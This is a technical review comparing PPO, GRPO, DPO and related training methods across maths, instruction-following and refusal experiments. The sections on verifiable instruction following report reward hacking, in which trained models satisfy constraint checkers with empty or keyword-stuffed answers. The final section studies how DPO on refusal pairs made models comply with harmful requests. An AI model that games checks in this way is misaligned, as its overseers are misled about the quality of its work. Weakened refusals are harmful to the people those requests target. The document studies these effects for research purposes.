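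Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tested it on other tasks. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 48.4%, PPO 50.3% and GRPO 50.8%. PPO was 0.4 points ahead on the MATH competition problems, and GRPO was 1.1 points ahead on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. With only one score per method, these differences are too small to show which is better. DAPO without its replacement of uniform groups scored highest, with 53.3% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MMLU-Pro, where GRPO scored 28.2%. Changing the details of GRPO therefore improved scores more than switching from PPO to GRPO.

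GRPO had a clearer lead in Xiong and colleagues' maths experiments, which tuned each method separately.

| Comparison | Model | Measure | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Reward on Countdown | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| Lian | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | GSM8K after Countdown training | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Average of three maths tests | 52.5% | 56.3% |
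| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Average of three maths tests | 26.9% | 28.4% |

PPO clearly beat GRPO in both accuracy and reward in another project, Logic-RL, which trained models on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The survey that describes the project, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warns that the result may not carry over to maths or code.

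The PPO setting λ can determine the outcome of the comparison. It controls how much a token's advantage depends on the final reward versus the value network's predictions along the way. The final reward counts in full for every token when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.95 its weight shrinks by 5% for each token of distance, leaving only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. The training signal for early reasoning steps then comes almost entirely from the value network's predictions, which may be poor.

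DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but came close to it at λ = 1. PPO won in Logic-RL, which used λ = 1. The result of a comparison that leaves PPO at the usual default may therefore depend more on λ than on the difference between the two methods. DeepSeek's remaining argument for GRPO is that finding the right λ for PPO takes extra training runs.

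GRPO's results can also depend heavily on its settings. Park and colleagues tested it on Countdown with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy without the division and 60% with it, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 84% and 86%. For the smaller model, this setting mattered far more than the choice between PPO and GRPO did in any experiment in the table.

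PPO and GRPO can also differ in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Park and colleagues trained with PPO on Countdown and sampled 32 answers to each puzzle. PPO's answers were more consistent, but GRPO found at least one correct answer to more of the puzzles, and PPO lost entropy faster. They used only one random seed for PPO, so these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, PPO would suit tasks that need a single reliable answer, and GRPO would suit tasks where a checker can pick the best of many.

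## Maths training at different model sizes

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on one model with 8 billion parameters. Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. The method that ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters ranked first at 7 billion. Part of this reversal disappears under more lenient marking, and the training settings may explain some of the rest.

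### Eight methods at four sizes

Li's software framework, oxRL, runs every method with the same code for loading models, training and testing. The study included about 240 training runs, all starting from Instruct models. Every method used problems from GSM8K's training set of 7,473. SFT trained the model to imitate the dataset's worked solutions, while DPO and its variants trained it on pairs of answers it had written itself. In GRPO, the model wrote four new answers to each problem, and a checker scored them.

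SimPO is a DPO variant that, unlike IPO and KTO, doesn't use a reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and its loss stays high until the chosen answer leads by a set margin. The scores below are the percentage of GSM8K test questions answered correctly, under strict marking.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
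| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 1.5B, GRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9, but at 0.5B it was slightly behind both. Li did not run GRPO at 3B or 7B, so the results don't establish whether GRPO's lead would continue in larger models. Li used SGRPO, a version that makes "some clear changes" to the original method, according to the oxRL documentation.

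GRPO's lead at 1.5B may not come from its update rule. DPO trained offline here, on stored answers, and offline DPO had also trailed both GRPO and online DPO at 8B. An online DPO run would have helped to separate the effect of the update rule from that of using stored answers. It is unclear whether Li made one, because the paper describes its ODPO variant as online DPO, while the oxRL project page describes it as "offset" DPO. GRPO also used more compute, 2.8 GPU-hours per run compared with 0.33 for DPO.

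The remaining two methods, GSPO and CISPO, are variants of GRPO. At 1.5B, GSPO reached 39.6%, so changing the variant of GRPO made a bigger difference than switching from GRPO to DPO. CISPO, which clips differently, scored 5.2%. Its clipping rule took effect 73–85% of the time, and its KL divergence stopped being a valid number. The settings probably explain this failure more than the method does.

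### Strict and lenient marking

Li reports scores for some models under both strict marking and lenient marking, which accepts the number in any format. These scores come from the original runs, before Li fixed the seed bug, so the 3B figures differ slightly from those above.

| Size | Training | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
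| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, whether training appears to help depends on how strictly answers are marked. SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the lenient score by 19. All three trained models scored much lower under lenient marking than the model they started from.

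At 7B, lenient marking puts DPO first and drops SimPO to fourth of five, less than a point above SFT. SimPO's rise from last place to first therefore depends on how answers are marked. DPO still overtakes SFT under lenient marking, going from 5.8 points behind at 1.5B to 4.7 points ahead at 7B.

Lenient marking also makes errors. At 7B, it rejected at least 64 of SimPO's answers that strict marking had accepted, perhaps because it picked up a different number from the text. Li takes the gap as a sign that SimPO formats its answers well. Counting an answer as correct if either method accepted it would have been fairer, but Li does not give that figure.

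Prompting could also make a model's score understate its ability. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores of 49.6%, 73.2%, 86.7% and 91.6% for the same four Instruct models, each higher than Li's best score at that size after training. Much of the measured improvement may therefore be the recovery of ability that the models already had but did not show under Li's test conditions. Li's prompts also varied with model size, with no worked examples for the 0.5B models and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

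### The settings behind the 7B result

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison but used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for the 7B models, so the 7B models differed from the smaller ones in training method as well as size. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. At rank 16, which Li used, the correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

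To test whether model size or LoRA caused the reversal, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full training, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. Li concludes that size caused the reversal, not LoRA. The evidence is weak because format failures dominated the 3B scores and could have hidden a difference between LoRA and full training. Full training at 7B would have been a direct test, but Li's hardware could not run it.

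The learning rate is another possible cause. All the methods used 10⁻⁶, which may have suited some better than others. SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B, and a higher rate might have helped it, since LoRA trains only a small number of weights. Training was also short, as the listed settings imply about 150 updates per run.

The seed bug affects the 7B results most. After fixing it, Li repeated the supervised and preference-training runs at 1.5B and some at 3B, but none at 7B. The two seeds for each main 7B method gave identical scores, so each score amounts to a single run. At 1.5B, the repeat runs lowered SimPO's average from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is smaller than either change, so it could easily be due to chance.

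### Maths gains that did not carry over

Li also tested the trained 1.5B models on MATH. On GSM8K, the best and worst of the five methods were 19.3 points apart. On MATH the gap was 0.54 points, with SFT highest at 27.0% and DPO lowest at 26.5%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gap is too small to rank the methods. Li does not give the untrained model's MATH score, so it is unclear whether training helped.

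On three general multiple-choice tests, the trained 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the untrained model. The 7B models were also within 0.6 points of their starting score. Li concludes that the choice of method matters only on the task used for training.

That conclusion may depend on how mild the training was. About 150 small updates could teach a model how to present a GSM8K answer without changing much else, which would explain the large gains on GSM8K and the lack of change elsewhere. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, longer training on chat lowered an 8B model's maths score by 12 points. The narrow spread in Li's results is therefore not good evidence that DPO or GRPO is harmless in general.

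### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5B model, using five seeds for each. No variant significantly beat plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.26%. Without the correction, 19 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time, even if no variant truly differed from plain DPO.

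ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPOP 53.6%, about 4 points above DPO, but their p-values of 0.013 and 0.019 missed the corrected threshold. Missing the threshold doesn't show that the variants are equally good. The experiment couldn't confirm a 4-point gain, so it can't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth only about 1 point. ORPO trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and DPOP discourages a fall in its probability, so both help to keep that answer probable. Likelihood displacement may therefore have held plain DPO back, although Li did not test this.

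The reported variation between seeds is also hard to interpret. For 12 of the 20 versions, every seed ended training with exactly the same loss, as would happen under the seed bug, yet test scores vary between seeds for all 20.

Li's settings probably explain SimPO's poor result. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced the method in *SimPO* (2024), recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a margin γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. SimPO multiplies the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers by β and then subtracts γ, so the gap needed to reach the margin is γ/β. The recommended settings need a gap of 0.2 to 0.75, which makes the chosen answer's tokens about 1.2 to 2.1 times as likely on average as the rejected answer's. Li's settings need a gap of 5, which makes them about 148 times as likely. The loss therefore kept pushing the answers apart long after it would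 have weakened under the recommended settings.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test of DPO variants in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by tuning each of eight methods separately. They tried several values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. Every method started from the same SFT model and used the same stored preference pairs. They found that the formula for scoring an answer made little difference. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two answers or treated each one separately.

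DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise methods push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down independently. If the chosen and rejected answers score 5 and 4, the pairwise loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same loss because the gap is the same. A simple pointwise loss, −log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected), is 4.02 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

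Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use some of the model's capacity to move both scores for a prompt up or down together. Pairwise methods do not have to account for such shifts and can correct pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. A toy experiment with very small networks supported this explanation, but the researchers do not extend the explanation to online training.

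The maths experiments used Qwen2.5 base models, trained on 52,864 preference pairs and scored by their average on six tests. Before preference training, the SFT models scored 22.2% at 7B and 24.0% at 14B. The pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped at 7B, scoring 28.9–30.2% and 28.4–29.4% respectively. At 14B, the pairwise methods all scored higher, at 31.5–32.8% compared with 30.8–31.0% for pointwise. At both sizes, every method improved on the SFT model by more than 6 points, while the choice of method changed the score by at most 2 points.

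The difference was clearer in chat. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0–21.5% and the pointwise versions 13.5–17.3%. As predicted, every pairwise version outscored every pointwise version. A random split of the eight methods into two groups of four would produce this result only once in 70 times (p = 0.014).

After tuning, SimPO ranked between the best and worst methods in the maths experiments. Its best β was 20 at both model sizes, 200 times the value Li had used. DPO had the highest average at 7B and was level with ORPO at 14B. These results agree with Li's advice to use plain DPO by default, and they are better evidence than Li's because the competing methods were reasonably well tuned.

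### When the best method changes the model least

A high score after training can also mean that a method did less damage than the others. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a larger model's maths answers with six offline methods. The model scored 94.0% on GSM8K before this training, 93.5% after DPO, and 87–88% after the other five methods.

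A second set of runs included GRPO with newly generated answers.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 94.0 | 16.7 |
| SFT | 87.6 | 6.7 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3 | 6.7 |
| DPO | 94.2 | 13.3 |
| Online GRPO | 93.7 | 20.0 |

DPO and online GRPO preserved the model's GSM8K accuracy, while SFT and offline GRPO reduced it. The AIME scores are too noisy to add much. The test has only 30 problems, and DPO solved nine of them in the first set of runs but four in the second.

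DPO also used a tenth of the other offline methods' learning rate, and it trained on about 1,800 preference pairs, compared with about 75,000 answers for the others. The resulting change to the weights was about 13 times smaller than SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues warn that the experiment can't separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of its learning rate. DPO may have done best simply because it barely changed a strong model.

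They also compared the directions in which the methods moved the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. SFT on all answers, SFT on correct answers only and a reward-weighted version had similarities of about 0.97. Similarity to SFT was about 0.7 for offline GRPO and only 0.025 for online GRPO. GRPO's advantage calculation therefore accounted for only part of the difference from SFT, most of which appeared when the model trained on its own new answers.

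Low similarity doesn't always mean that two models behave differently, since two SFT runs with different seeds had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.36. But within a single seed, the contrast between offline and online GRPO is large. The two methods also used different learning rates and training lengths, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole contrast.

### Accuracy and faithful reasoning

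A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which the answer alone doesn't show. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared GRPO and DPO on Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with LoRA and tested each on 200 GSM8K questions. The table also gives the scores Qwen's developers reported for the models before this training.

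| Size | DPO accuracy | GRPO accuracy | Untrained, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% | 73.2% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% | 86.7% |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% | 91.6% |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% | 94.8% |

GRPO was far ahead at 7B, but at 14B the difference was only three questions. Mohammadi and colleagues did not run their own tests of the untrained models, so they can't say how much either method helped. They attribute the drop at 3B to hyperparameters unsuited to that size. Answer format is a simpler explanation, because the untrained 3B model had also scored far below the 1.5B model under Li's strict marking.

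The study measured faithfulness in two ways. A program checked whether the model's reasoning logically implied a reference explanation, and a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. On the first measure, DPO scored 0.313 at 1.5B parameters and 0.314 at 14B, while GRPO scored 0.476 and 0.491. On the second, DPO rose from 0.134 to 0.576 over the same range, and GRPO rose from 0.120 to 0.748. At 7B, GRPO scored higher than DPO on both measures.

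Both measures capture the quality of an explanation more than its faithfulness. A model could reach an answer one way and then write a sound explanation that describes another. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work that used a more direct test, which puts a misleading hint in the prompt and checks whether the model reports using it.

The training also gave GRPO an advantage on these measures, because its rewards covered the format of the reasoning as well as the answer. DPO learned from stored preference pairs with no such reward. On the first measure, GRPO was already well ahead of DPO at 1.5B, even though it solved fewer problems, and its score barely changed as the models became more accurate. This suggests the measure reflected how GRPO's answers were laid out. Training DPO on pairs chosen by the same four rewards would show how much of the lead comes from GRPO itself.

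## Following instructions that a program can check

IFEval uses scripts to check constraints such as word limits, required keywords and fixed formats, and these scripts can also supply a training signal. They don't measure the general quality that judges rate on AlpacaEval, so training can raise one score while lowering the other or barely changing it. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on general preferences, its strict IFEval score rose only from 32.4% to 34.0%.

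### From a checker to a reward or a preference pair

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, in exactly three sentences that include the word "wavelength". The policy generates four answers, and the checker tests each answer against each constraint separately. For GRPO, the reward can be 1 only if an answer passes every check (all-pass), or it can be the share of checks passed (pass-rate).

| Answer | Three sentences | Keyword | Advantage, all-pass | Advantage, pass-rate |
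|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear explanation | Yes | Yes | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| B: a clear explanation | Yes | No | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| C: a thorough explanation in six sentences | No | No | −1.00 | −1.51 |
| D: "Wavelength. Wavelength. Wavelength." | Yes | Yes | +1.00 | +0.90 |

With either reward, GRPO makes A and D more likely and the most thorough answer, C, less likely. The original formula divides by length, so it reinforces each token of D more strongly than each token of A. The pass-rate reward at least penalises B less than C.

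For DPO, the chosen answer must pass every check and the rejected one must fail at least one. This allows four pairs, with A or D chosen and B or C rejected. Choosing A over B mostly teaches the policy to include the keyword. Choosing D over C teaches it to prefer a repeated word to a full explanation. A and D are never paired because both pass every check.

As in maths, a prompt provides no training signal for DPO, or for GRPO with the all-pass reward, if every answer fails. This is common when prompts combine several constraints, but sampling more answers often produces one that passes. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' IFEval scores rose by more than 20% when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one.

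### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint templates. They wrote IFBench, a test of 300 prompts with 58 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or using only words whose length is a prime number. They trained models on IFEval's templates and 29 others that do not appear in IFBench, so of the two tests, only IFBench uses constraints the models had not seen in training.

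They then compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, constraints and checkers. Both methods started from Tülu 3 8B, either after SFT alone or after SFT and general preference training with DPO.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
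| SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on familiar constraints, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. On unseen constraints it led by only 3.4 and 1.3 points. With 300 prompts, the difference between two IFBench scores has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the experiment doesn't show that GRPO generalises better.

GRPO trained on 16 new answers to each prompt, while the DPO pairs came from five other models. Those models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of their answers. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five. DPO therefore learned mostly from easy prompts, whereas the GRPO policy could keep attempting the hard ones.

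### When DPO also uses new answers

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, with 16 new answers per prompt for every method. Their version of DPO used every pair in which one answer passed all the checks that the other passed and at least one more. In the sky example, this adds the pair of B and C. Each score is the percentage of held-out prompts on which the model met every constraint, averaged over three seeds. MulDimIF is a separate dataset with its own training prompts.

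| Test | Before | Online DPO | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues' data | 27.1 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| MulDimIF | 57.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.1 |

DPO now led by about 4 points on the first dataset and was level with GRPO on the second. Before training, 17.7% of the groups in the first dataset gave GRPO a signal under the all-pass reward, compared with 47.7% under the pass-rate reward. DPO could also use 47.7% of the groups, so having more usable groups can't explain its lead over pass-rate GRPO. All methods used the same learning rate in these runs, which may have suited DPO better. In the same paper's programming experiments, where the researchers tuned each method's learning rate, DPO scored slightly below GRPO.

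These results agree with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that new answers matter more than the update rule. They do not measure performance on unseen constraints, because the held-out prompts used the same constraint templates as the training prompts.

Training on stored answers can also make a model lose a format it already knows. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to output audio settings in a fixed format. Offline DPO broke the format when the KL coefficient was low, while GRPO kept it in every answer even with no KL penalty. Under GRPO, each malformed answer received a reward of −1, a correction that DPO's stored pairs can't provide.

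### Better constraint scores, worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues' final GRPO model, also trained from Tülu 3 8B after DPO, reached 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. The GRPO model in the direct comparison started from the same model but reached only 30.6 on IFBench, so how GRPO was run mattered far more for unseen constraints than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Using several constraints per prompt helped, as did varying settings such as the number of sentences over a wide range.

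However, the final model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and set a minimum length and several required keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. This reward hacking resembles answer D.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in five setups, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GRPO with a constraint checker raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%. A judge model also rated how well each answer met the underlying request, ignoring the added constraint, and that rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

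Some constraints conflict with a good answer, but those conflicts can't explain the whole drop in quality. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model already met the constraints before training. One such prompt asked the model to explain some code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a sound explanation that passed the check, while the trained model answered only "config".

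Training also made the models worse at following other kinds of instructions. On three benchmarks that grade answers against detailed rubrics, they scored higher than before training on only 14 of 45 measures.

Much larger models can also produce empty answers that pass. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive explanation when the prompt contained only a question. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which IFBench counts as a success.

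The problem comes from the reward, so DPO could also learn to game a checker from pairs that the checker has labelled. Offline pairs probably reduce this gaming, because other models wrote the chosen answers without any pressure to exploit this particular checker. Online DPO lacks that protection. Yamashita and colleagues did not have a judge rate their models' answers, so gaming may account for part of the gains they report for both DPO and GRPO.

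### Repairing the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model trained on general preferences. If the checker gave an answer a positive reward, they added 1 to that reward when the reward model scored the answer above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. In the sky example with the all-pass reward, A would now earn 2 and D 0.5. D's advantage would fall from +1.00 to −0.15, so training would make D slightly less likely.

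| Training from Tülu 3 8B after DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with checker | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO with checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

After 1,100 steps, the mixed reward had prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but achieved only a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues' runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps, so shorter training may account for part of the difference. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter rule that gives zero reward when a language model judges that the answer does not fulfil the instruction's intent.

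A stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the penalty that restored answer quality raised the IFBench score only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

The paper's own method, CALIF, uses the reference model to detect answers that ignore the request. It measures the probability that the reference model assigns to an answer when given the request without its constraints. An answer that passes at least one check earns a small bonus if this probability lies between those of two answers generated by the reference model, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. An answer more probable than both earns no reward at all. This upper limit is necessary because simply rewarding probability had produced long, repetitive text.

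Across the five setups, CALIF raised the IFBench score from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.6. That gain is less than half of ordinary GRPO's, but some of ordinary GRPO's came from answers like "config".

### What reasoning training does to constraints

Constraint following can also get worse when the reward doesn't depend on it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with a specified phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

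The training experiments used SFT on worked solutions from a larger reasoning model, GRPO with a checker for the final answer, or both. The format reward was a 0.1 bonus for marking where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The results below are for the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

| Training | All constraints met | Average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1% |
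| SFT, then GRPO | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| GRPO with format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other three models started at about 10% and lost roughly 2 points at most, which could be chance. Base models follow few constraints to begin with, so their scores have little room to fall. Models that had already learned to follow instructions lost more. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0% on IFEval, while s1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, scored 58.0%. s1-32B was trained with SFT on reasoning examples, so GRPO did not cause this drop. Fu and colleagues did not test DPO.

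Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model further reinforcement learning with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met all constraints rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its maths average fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share of problems on which it met all constraints fell to 14.3%, and its maths average rose to 39.8%.

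One proposed explanation is that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the final answer. In support of this, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's constraint score from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Later training results suggest that the reward is largely responsible for this trade-off, which Fu and colleagues describe as inherent. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with checks on both the maths answer and the constraints, then tested it on MathIF with reasoning switched on.

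| Training | All constraints met | Correct answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.9% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 70.5% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| Online DPO | 72.6% | 40.2% | 31.9% |

Both abilities improved together. In the last column, DPO beat pass-rate GRPO by only five problems, but the all-pass reward did clearly worse. How the checks were combined therefore mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The model was trained on 14 of MathIF's 15 constraint types, so it was again following familiar constraints.

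Reasoning can help even with unseen constraints if the training reward covers constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train a model from the Llama 3.1 8B base model that reasoned before answering. It scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for their GRPO model built from Tülu 3. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) also improved reasoning models' instruction following while maintaining their reasoning performance, using a reward based on the models' own internal signals.

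Instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in, are even harder for models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that several open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, followed them less than 25% of the time. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) compared ways of training Qwen3-32B to follow them. Training on lightly edited reasoning worked better than GRPO and preserved most of the model's maths ability. One version of SFT taught the model to follow the instructions about as well, but sharply reduced its maths accuracy.

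## Why training a model to refuse with DPO can make it refuse less

DPO can weaken refusals even when its preference pairs are meant only to teach refusal. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test and held back 15% of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model picked the preferred answer.

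After one pass of DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the held-back prompts fell by similar amounts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, both of Llama's answers before training were refusals in almost the same words, but after training it wrote the email.

### Two refusals in one pair

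The training data never ranked a compliant answer above a refusal. But for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and DPO still trained the model to favor one over the other. Two refusals of the same request share most of their wording and have similar internal representations, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The DPO loss can fall even when both become less likely, and here much of the lost probability went to compliant answers.

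Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement, although several groups had already noticed it. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can raise the probability of the opposite answer even when it trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. In one experiment, OLMo-1B was asked whether it agreed with a statement, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within the first five updates. By the 25th update, most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no", a separate token, so the swing to "Yes" was temporary. The refusal runs lasted only about a dozen updates, so they don't show whether longer training would have brought the refusals back.

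"Yes" gains because of how a model chooses a word. The model compares its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a vector for each word, and a closer match gives a higher score. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels what the words have in common, including most of their negative meaning.

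In an invented example with two-number vectors, the first number stands for agreement. "Never" is a stronger refusal than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 1), and the update moves the internal state by half of that.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
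| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | −1.0 | 80.0% | 54.6% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −2.0 | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +1.5 | 5.0% | 41.6% |

"No" is now more than 14 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times, so the loss has fallen as intended. In the real models, Razin and colleagues checked six pairs of words, and each time the larger part of the difference between the two words' vectors was perpendicular to the chosen word's vector, so most of the internal state's movement did not raise the chosen word's score. They also prove that in this one-word setting the chosen word can't lose probability if training changes only the word vectors. The drop in probability comes from moving the internal state, which affects the scores of all words at once.

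### Finding the pairs that cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how alike a pair looks to the model being trained. The version they used for refusals is

$$\bar h_{\text{chosen}}\cdot\bar h_{\text{rejected}}-\left\|\bar h_{\text{chosen}}\right\|^2$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average of the model's internal states just before each token of the answer. A higher score means a more similar pair. If the chosen answer's average is (3, 1), a rejected answer at (3, 0) gives 9 − 10 = −1, and one at (−1, 2) gives −1 − 10 = −11. Calculating the scores takes one pass through the data, without any training.

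They tested an earlier version of the score, which uses sums instead of averages, on general preference data. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with each group covering a different range of scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses. Because the sums depended heavily on answer length, they switched to averages for the refusal data.

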